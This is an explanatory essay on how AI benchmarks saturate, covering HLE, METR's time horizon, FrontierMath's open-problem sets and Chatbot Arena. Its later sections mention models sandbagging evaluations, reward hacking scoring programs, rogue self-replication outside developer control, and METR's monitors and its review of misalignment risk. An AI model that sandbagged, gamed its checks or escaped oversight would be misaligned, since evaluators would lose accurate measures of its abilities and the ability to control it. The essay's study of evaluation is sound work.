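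The way HLE's questions were chosen may have put o1 at a disadvantage in the first results. DeepSeek-R1, which came out after the organisers had chosen the questions, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, slightly ahead of o1's 8.0% on the full exam. The organisers had used o1, but not R1, to filter the questions, so we can't infer from R1's lead which model was better. This problem matters less over time, because people no longer use HLE to compare the models of 2024.

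*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues against choosing questions because models fail them. On Bowman and Dahl's view, a benchmark should cover the skills a task requires, in roughly the proportions the task requires them. Filtering removes whatever the current model already does well, including things any competent model must be able to do, so a later model could get worse at those things without its score showing it. They conclude that a question can belong in a good test even if models answer it correctly, and that models failing it is not enough reason to include it. This seems right for a test of overall competence. It has less force against HLE, whose organisers wanted to find the limits of models, and anyone who wants to check the basics can run an older benchmark alongside it.

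### Filtering again

Defenders of the method reply that these faults come from stopping too early. If each round starts from a better model, different weaknesses come up, and over many rounds the questions should cover most of the task. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They collected 20 rounds of inference questions about a small set of passages, retraining the model as they went. For comparison, they also collected questions from writers who were not trying to fool a model. The adversarial questions were harder and more varied, and had fewer accidental clues to the answer. Models trained on them made 26% fewer errors on a separate test written by experts.

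That is good evidence that filtering doesn't have to narrow a dataset. It is weaker evidence that repeated rounds make a lasting evaluation, because Wallace and colleagues were studying training data, and their model improved only by learning from the questions collected so far. Models tested on a real benchmark improve for many other reasons, and the benchmark's writers have to find questions outside a few familiar passages.

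HLE has been updated, but it has not had a second round of question collection on the scale of the first. The Center for AI Safety maintains a version called HLE-Rolling, whose September 2026 update corrected errors and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. If that set consists of private questions from the original collection, updates of this kind will eventually use it up.

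Evaluators can also filter an existing test. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, by dropping the 30 that each of seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. This avoids the handicap, because all seven had full marks on those 30, so their order can't change. Every gap between their scores becomes 70/40, or 1.75, times as wide. But the remaining 40 problems are no harder than before. GPT-6 Astra's leading score of 72% on the subset would be 84% on the full set if it solved the 30 that were dropped.

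A full second round of HLE would be expensive. If a model that scores 61.4% on HLE did about as well on all 13,000 questions that survived in 2024, roughly 5,000 of the original 70,000 submissions would remain. If 3,500 of those had wrong answer keys, as supposed earlier, they would make up about 70% of the remaining questions. The real share could be much lower, but reviewers would have to find a few good questions among many bad ones, in subjects where few people can tell the difference.

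One round of filtering has done little more than delay high scores. The length of the delay has depended mostly on how soon a much stronger model arrived, which took two months for SWAG and a little over two years for the third round of Adversarial NLI. HLE has held up comparatively well. The rise from o1's 8.0% to Opus 5.5's 61.4% is a gain of about 500 Elo points, less than half of FrontierMath's gain over a similar period. But if 18% of the answer keys are wrong across the whole of HLE, those errors could account for nearly half of the questions that Opus 5.5 is still marked wrong on, and part of HLE's difficulty would come from them.

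## METR's time horizon: longer tasks and the search for an upper limit

A task can be hard simply because it is long. Someone who spends two days debugging a program may find no single step difficult, but each repair can expose another fault, and it helps to remember what has already failed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has used length as its measure of difficulty since March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

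Tasks can always be longer, so this scale has no maximum. It is easier to interpret than an Elo rating, although people often mistake it for the time a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From human hours to a curve

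METR first times people on most of its tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them the same instructions as the models. A program scores the result. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours is rated at two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

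Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / task length)))

P is the chance of success, and the log₂ term is the number of doublings between the task's length and the model's horizon. This is the formula for exams and matches with a slope added, using the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of the task's length as difficulty. The slope sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates it separately for each model.

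For example, if a model has a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is about 77%. On a 16-hour task, two doublings longer than the horizon, the chance is about 23%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model's odds of success are four to one. For this model, that is 2.3 doublings below its 50% horizon, or about 48 minutes.

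With this slope, doubling a task's length makes it about 104 Elo points harder, so a generation of models that gained 200 points would have almost four times the time horizon of the previous generation.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Testing a model on new tasks is therefore more informative than repeating the same ones.

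### Running out of long tasks

A scale with no maximum can still saturate, because any set of tasks has a longest task. Suppose a suite has five tasks that take people 16 hours each and none that take longer, and every model has a slope of 0.6.

| Model's horizon | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Expected number of 16-hour tasks solved, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
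| 4 hours | 77% | 50% | 23% | 1.2 |
| 16 hours | 92% | 77% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 64 hours | 97% | 92% | 77% | 3.8 |
| 256 hours | 99% | 97% | 92% | 4.6 |

Between the last two rows, the horizon quadruples, but the model solves on average less than one more of the five 16-hour tasks. A model with a 64-hour horizon that tried each of these tasks once would have about a 27% chance of solving all five. If a model solved every task in the suite on every run, its horizon would have no finite estimate, because a longer horizon always makes a perfect record more likely. A perfect record would still rule out a short horizon, so saturation mainly makes the upper end of the estimate less certain.

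METR's real suite is close to this example. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so in January 2026 METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and none takes more than 30. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

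Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, was close to the limit of what the suite could measure. METR's corrected estimate of the model's time horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and experts often guessed how long those tasks take.

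For strong models such as Opus 4.6, figures published before 3 March 2026 are higher than later ones because of a mistake in METR's statistics. METR's fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model solves most of the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, and making the curve shallower moves that crossing to longer tasks. METR reports in a note on the correction that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

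The same note shows how much the estimate still depends on choices of this kind. When METR's analyst counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and removing them makes it steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

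Opus 4.6's horizon also falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, which makes contamination a less likely explanation. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks, and Opus 4.6 did well on similar tasks elsewhere. Its success rate on one of the five was 100%, compared with 0% for Opus 4.5. Because there are so few long tasks, being good at one kind of work can add hours to a model's horizon.

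The human times are uncertain too. METR's analyst estimated that four in five individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four in five expert estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are probably overestimated on average, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though the analyst could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found a bias in the other direction, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. Accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. In the same reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions, so the growth rate is much better established than any model's horizon.

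Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used 26 models to fit a curve that converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a model whose horizon grew from three minutes to 30 had improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of length. The suite had no tasks that take weeks, so whether this pattern continues at that length is an open question.

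METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026. Metavert gives the model's estimated time horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and quotes METR calling this "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Also on 8 May, METR added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The new suite of November 2026

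On 20 November, METR published results from a new suite that includes some more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had estimated that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40. If a work week means 40 hours, models reached about that higher figure before the end of the year.

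The open-ended tasks address another weakness of the old suite, which is that it contained only work a program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while it rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar." Models have therefore progressed on this kind of work, but nobody has a good way to express that progress in hours.

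A model with a 40-hour time horizon can't necessarily take over an employee's work week. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and an employee who knows the code would often need less time. METR has also found that models do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

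A separate suite has already reached the same limit as METR's old one. It measures the length of tasks that models can do without chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* places Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra is close to saturating the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had made a median forecast that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028.

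### What a long task costs

Extending the scale means writing longer tasks and having people complete them. If METR wanted 30 tasks of 40 hours each, with four people attempting each task, it would need 4,800 hours of expert work, or more than two years for one person working full time. Failed attempts also use up hours, but they provide no completion times under METR's method. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and so will the human hours needed to time the same number of frontier tasks. METR can save money by having experts estimate task lengths instead, but this adds the extra error described above.

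A long task must be a single piece of work that doesn't split up easily. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could each do one. The task must also be clear enough for a stranger to start on, and a program must be able to check the result. Much of the work that takes people months fails at least one of these requirements, because it involves other people or its goals change along the way.

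METR then has to run each model. It tries different software for giving the model tools, launches about a thousand runs, and repairs tasks that break. It also searches the results for reward hacking, where a model passes by exploiting the scoring program. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

All this gives models time to catch up while a test is still being built. MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code, was already partly saturated during its development. A team might start writing week-long tasks because the best models can only manage a day's work. If the models' time horizon doubles two or three times before the tasks are ready, those tasks could fall in the middle of the models' range.

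METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on real work directly, which avoids the need to write test tasks. It ran a randomised trial in which software developers did some of their work with AI and some without. METR now considers this method unreliable. Better models made the trial harder to run, though not harder for the models. Some developers refused to take part or withheld the work they expected AI to help with most, so the trial probably underestimated the speed-up. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

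### Ruling out dangerous abilities

METR built the time horizon partly to judge whether a model could do dangerous things on its own. A model might automate AI research and development, speeding up AI progress beyond what people can oversee. It might also replicate itself and keep running outside its developer's control, which is called rogue replication. A developer passes a test for these abilities when its model fails the tasks, so the useful estimate is the highest time horizon the model could plausibly have.

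In late 2025, METR could still put an upper limit on a model's time horizon. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with the upper end of the range at 350 minutes. Automating a research project would require completing far longer tasks. The estimate, along with other benchmark scores and METR's own impressions, supported METR's conclusion that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

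The argument becomes weaker as models approach the end of the suite, even if they are still far from dangerous. Under a hypothetical rule that a model is safe to release if the upper end of its interval is below 40 hours, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pass, with an upper end just under six hours. Opus 4.6 would fail because its interval extends to 66 hours, although METR's best estimate was 12. Its developer couldn't tell from the result whether the model is too capable or the test has too few long tasks.

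By June 2026 METR could no longer use its tasks alone to set an upper limit on a new model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick upper bound. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to bound the model's abilities by testing alone. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It reached this view partly by judgement. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR also relied on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

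These weaknesses matter because a researcher who pursues the wrong measure for weeks wastes that time. But an evaluator who sees a few bad decisions can't easily tell how often a model makes them, or whether the next version will. The conclusion now depends on how METR interprets the model's behaviour, whereas six months earlier METR could cite a number.

METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied more on the developer. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on work that a program can check. It based this mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic knows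 much more about how useful its models are in its own research than any outside test can show, but it also wants to release them, which is a reason to seek evidence from other sources too.

Models have also outgrown tests of hacking ability, and faster. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. Under eight months later, on 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had compromised its most difficult network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so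 the result doesn't show that they could break into any well-defended company. But no one can now cite the institute's hardest range as evidence that these models lack the ability.

A failure would have been weaker evidence about the model's ability than these successes, because the model may have had poor tools or too little time, or may have been deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Evaluators therefore have to argue both that the tasks were hard enough and that the model was trying. METR uses automated monitors to look for sandbagging.

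Developers who can't show that a model is incapable of serious harm have to show that it wouldn't cause such harm or that their safeguards would stop it. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. In June, however, METR's hardest software tasks had failed to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

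## FrontierMath Open Problems and Erdős: questions nobody has answered

METR has to pay people to complete its tasks to measure how long they take, and this costs more as the tasks get longer. Unsolved mathematics problems avoid that cost because mathematicians have already spent years failing to solve them. They are also free of contamination at first, since no solution exists for a model to memorise. However, the answers are hard to mark because nobody can write an answer key.

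A grader doesn't need an answer key if an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, a Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. Nobody had found one until August 2026. A computer can check a proposed grid in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. It could never try every grid, because the number of possible grids has more than 134,000 digits.

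Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no such object to check. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, makes the same kind of grading possible for these problems. A proof in Lean spells out every step in enough detail for a program called the kernel to confirm that it follows from the rules of logic. Checking a proof this way is far easier than discovering it.

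Epoch AI has built a benchmark around each method. FrontierMath: Open Problems uses programs to check mathematical objects, and FrontierMath Erdős requires Lean proofs. Both differ from FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 4, whose authors knew the answers.

### A custom verifier for each problem

Epoch AI announced the pilot version of *FrontierMath* Open Problems in January 2026, with 14 problems that mathematicians had proposed from their own research. One was to find a polynomial with whole-number coefficients whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, called the Mathieu group M23. Mathematicians believed such a polynomial existed, and software can quickly test a candidate, but no known technique could find one. Contributors guessed how long the best-suited mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of solving their problem. The guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten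 years, and contributors warned that these numbers might be no better than noise.

Some problems require a construction that works for every whole number. A program can't check infinitely many cases, so the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on large numbers for which nobody has a construction. An algorithm that succeeds is very likely to work in general, but passing the test doesn't prove that it does. High Learning Rate's *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026) reports that passing the verifier was not enough for one problem, about the 2-adic absolute Galois group. Epoch AI marked it solved in July, after David Roe and David Turturean had turned the models' output into a full proof.

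The first AI solution that Epoch AI announced came in March. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which are collections of sets of points. The mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson conjectured the result in 2019 and had tried several times to prove it without success. Brian had wondered whether GPT-5.4 Pro's approach might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out.

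Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that other models then got four attempts each. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the problem once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the standard GPT-5.4 solved it twice each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking failed every time. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all four attempts about 32% of the time, but three such models would fail all 12 only about 3% of the time. So at least some of the newer models had probably gained an ability that the three that failed lacked.

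### Changes to the list

On 31 July, Epoch AI expanded the list to 50 problems and removed three. One was the hypergraph problem, which Epoch AI now considered not notable enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that even the lowest notability tier requires a problem to be at least ten years old, and this conjecture dated from 2019. Epoch AI said the content of the AI solution did not affect the decision. In March, however, it had removed another problem that had an AI-generated solution, saying that no solution to it would be publishable in its own right.

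Both removals may have been correct, but they are a little awkward for a benchmark that Epoch AI called a preregistration of which problems are interesting. If a problem is reassessed mainly after a model has solved it, the list will lose solved problems faster than equally minor unsolved ones, and models will look weaker on the remaining list than they would have on the original.

Epoch AI removed the other two problems in July because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One of them had been the pilot's example of a potential breakthrough. It asked for an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once. In September Epoch AI removed another problem, which asked for a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that there was one small enough for the verifier to check.

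Epoch AI also changed how it labels who solved a problem. On 11 August, it marked the M23 problem as solved by humans, although the team had used AI. One member thought it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. The next day, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard matrix as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude. On 16 September, it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people probably would not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve on its own. It relabelled several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions in any analysis that only distinguishes between human and AI.

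By mid-September, AI had helped solve at least three problems, not counting those removed as too minor: the M23 polynomial, the Hadamard matrix and the 2-adic group. Epoch AI doesn't report this as a percentage score for any model, because it retires a problem once someone publishes a solution. Later models can't earn credit for that problem, so the list doesn't show how they compare with the model that first helped solve it.

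OpenAI is the only organisation that has bought access to the verifiers. It also had access to problems and solutions from the original FrontierMath, which made its high scores on that benchmark harder to trust. Open Problems has no known solutions to reveal, but a developer with a verifier can test as many attempts as it likes and may find one that exploits a flaw in the verifier. Buyers must report any success to Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem.

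### Erdős problems in Lean

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has catalogued 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), of which 652 were still unsolved in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Mathematicians had worked on some of the problems for generations and had hardly looked at others. Bloom had criticised people for treating the whole catalogue as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

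Bloom selected the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), choosing ones he considered difficult and interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this as a personal judgement. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of Bloom's, and one insight might conceivably solve all seven.

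AI companies announce successes without saying how many other problems their models tried. The benchmark is meant to fix this by having every model make one attempt at each of its 68 conjectures. A model works without human help for up to 72 hours and can spend up to $300 on each conjecture. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

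A model can prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task, whereas a search in Open Problems can never succeed if the object doesn't exist. A program called Comparator checks that the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on exactly match the official statement, so a model can't redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true. Comparator then runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel.

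GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 in the first official run, published on 1 September, for a score of 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or different software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures:

| Erdős problem | Subject | Outcome | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
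|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Tree-shaped patterns in networks with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have without a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

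Erdős called problem 1 "perhaps my first serious problem" and dated it to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as the powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that, however small the fraction, a large enough n allows a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n.

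### What $300 buys

Astra also solved problem 1 during the official run. Epoch AI's software had calculated Astra's spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half of Astra's, so every attempt had a larger budget than intended. At the correct prices, the solution to problem 1 cost $405, which exceeded the intended budget, so it did not count. If OpenAI had charged half as much for Astra, the same run would have scored three out of 68. With a budget fixed in dollars, the test gets easier whenever prices fall, even if models don't improve.

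Raising the budget produces more solutions, but each one costs more. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had two to five completed attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. Astra solved two problems every time it tried them and never solved most of the others. The 68 conjectures evidently differ a great deal in difficulty, so an average score is a poor measure of how close a model is to solving the next one.

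The score also depends on a model's skill at writing proofs in Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page written proof. A later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that was missing from Lean's standard library. A human reader accepts a citation to such a result, but the Lean version had to prove it from scratch. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. The benchmark will also get easier as people and AI add to the library, because models will have less to prove themselves.

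Open Problems avoids this burden because its verifiers accept an object without an explanation of how the model found it, but they can only test problems whose solution is an object or algorithm. Any benchmark of written proofs needs expert readers. First Proof, a recurring test of AI on research mathematics, uses them to grade its answers.

### Famous problems solved with AI

Soon after the Erdős benchmark appeared, AI solved open problems in far larger numbers. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI classed 63% of the results as full solutions (about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted) and 27% as solutions of special cases.

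OpenAI estimated that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000. This is close to the Erdős benchmark's budget, but the estimate covers only problems that produced results. If the failed attempts used similar amounts, each full solution would have cost about 17 times as much. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. In the first days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

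One paper in the release concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis puts all the zeros still in question on the centre line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver along each edge, which narrows farther up and down the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are no zeros in the outer eighth on each side. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the full hypothesis while working with internal Claude models.

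These results did not fit the forecast of Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, one of the mathematicians who helped choose the problems for Open Problems. He said in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that he expected AI's breakthrough proofs, for at least a year, to be fairly short and mostly produce counterexamples or rare objects. But only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, and the paper on the zeta function was 199 pages long.

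Romik had also pointed out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would suit Open Problems, because a program could check that a zero lies off the critical line, but that a proof would not. So the most famous result that AI has helped to prove could never have counted on that benchmark. It would fit the Erdős benchmark's format, since the Lean statement of October's partial result took only nine lines.

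### Whether a list of unsolved problems can saturate

Mathematics will not run out of questions, because, as Bloom observes, a solved problem always has a harder variant. A benchmark of unsolved problems can still saturate, because it is a particular list and models can solve everything on it that is solvable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, up from 5 at the launch two months earlier. That is a quarter of the list within three months of its selection. OpenAI's release accounted for many of the solutions. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it isn't any one model's score.

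Once people publish solutions, later models may learn them in training. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. Suppose an older model solved 10 of the 68 conjectures, or 15%, and a newer one could solve 20, including 17 whose solutions are now public. On the remaining 51, the newer model would solve three and score 6%. If the older model's 10 were all among the 17, it would score zero, so the newer model would still rank higher. But the newer model's 6% would look worse than the older model's published 15%. The benchmark gets harder in this case because the easiest problems leave the list first. It also gets smaller, and will eventually be too small to distinguish between models.

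Nobody knows the maximum score on Open Problems. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. On a list of 50, that would leave between 30 and 45 solvable problems. If models solved 32 and then stopped making progress, an observer couldn't tell whether they had solved every solvable problem or had reached the limit of their ability. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who helped choose the problems, concludes that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated," which is a much weaker claim than that it will never be saturated.

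Adding problems would help, but evaluators can't produce good ones at will. A newly invented variant may be hard, or it may be easy but unfamiliar. The evidence that an old problem is hard comes from years of failed attempts to solve it. If AI solves the well-studied problems faster than mathematicians can accumulate such evidence for new ones, evaluators will have to guess more often how hard a problem is.

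### Tasks with no known best result

Another approach is to score how good a solution is, so that a model can always try to improve on the last one. For example, mathematicians keep track of the highest known rank among elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. The rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. To claim a record, someone publishes an equation with enough solutions, and a computer confirms that they are independent.

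Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. A record may stand for years because no curve of higher rank exists, or because such curves are too hard to find. The mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and that record stood until 2024, when Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29.

Epoch AI counts an Open Problems entry about beating a record, such as the one on elliptic curves of large rank, as solved after the first improvement. Mathematicians have usually put much less effort into beating the new record than the old one, so the next improvement is harder to interpret. Epoch AI plans to keep testing models against the new targets but by default will not count those targets as official entries.

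Several AI benchmarks apply the same idea to computing. In AlgoTune, a model rewrites numerical programs to run faster, and its score is the speed-up over a reference version. ALE-Bench uses programming contests on problems such as routing and scheduling, where finding the perfect answer is impractical and contestants compete for the best approximate one. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent gets a partly trained language model and limited computing time to train it further, and the agent's score depends on how well the resulting model does on a set of standard tests.

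Such tasks can saturate, with scores bunching up near a maximum that nobody has stated. Suppose models are scored on how many times faster they make a program that takes 100 seconds, five of which it needs to read its data. The best possible score is 20, although the evaluators may not know this. A model that cuts the time to 10 seconds scores 10, and a better one that cuts it to six scores 16.7. Two excellent models might then reach 5.2 and 5.1 seconds and score 19.2 and 19.6, a difference that could easily be measurement noise.

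The scoring method can also limit how high a model scores. If evaluators rank a model's ALE-Bench result among those of the original human contestants, the model can't place higher than first. In PostTrainBench, the agent trains another model, which can't score above 100% on an ordinary test with an answer key.

Gains also become rarer when the quantity being improved has no limit. In the simplest kind of search, a model generates candidates at random and keeps the best. The chance that the nth candidate sets a record by beating all the earlier ones is 1/n, because each is equally likely to be the best. On average, the first 10 candidates set about 2.9 records, the first 100 about 5.2 and the first 1,000 about 7.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 2.3 records, however good the best possible candidate is.

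A better model would propose better candidates and so beat the record sooner. A developer can get the same result from a weaker model by paying for more attempts, so a new record is evidence of greater ability only if we know the budget.

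## Chatbot Arena and First Proof: people and models as judges

A program can time other software or check a record-breaking curve, but it can't measure how good an essay or a business plan is, so a person or a model has to judge. A judge who only decides which of two answers is better needs no answer key. The main reason to expect open-ended judgement to keep up with improving models is that it has no maximum score, since someone could always write a better answer than today's best.

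Comparing two models' answers only works if the judge can see the difference. If both answers look excellent, the judge can only guess, and the test stops separating the models even though both could still improve. In the sample that Akhtar and colleagues studied, open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. How soon judges stop seeing differences depends on who they are, and evaluators have tried the public, experts and other models.

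### How Chatbot Arena counts votes

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by public vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. On 22 November, the site's main text ranking included 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

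The organisers use the Bradley–Terry formula to find the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would win more often.

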